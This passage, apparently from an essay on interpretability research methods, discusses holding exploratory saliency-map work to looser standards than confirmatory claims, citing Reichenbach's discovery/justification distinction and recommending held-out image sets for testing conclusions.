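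The people who propose stricter standards mostly agree that exploratory work can be held to looser ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts work meant to generate hypotheses. Šekrst and Geld ask less of a description that only suggests where to look next than of one that goes into an audit. They cite the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between discovery and justification, which holds that the origin of a hypothesis doesn't affect whether it is justified. A researcher may find a hypothesis by looking at any maps, in any colours and in any order. The rules apply once the researcher draws a conclusion about the network or the explanation method.

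Exploration and testing can blur, because a paper may present a striking map as exploration but state the conclusion in its title. Moshkovitz and colleagues include in their checklist for explainability papers whether the claims are falsifiable, and a reviewer could ask this about such a title. Researchers can also keep the stages separate by setting aside half of the photographs before they look at any heatmaps. They can then explore the other half freely and test their conclusions on the photographs they set aside.
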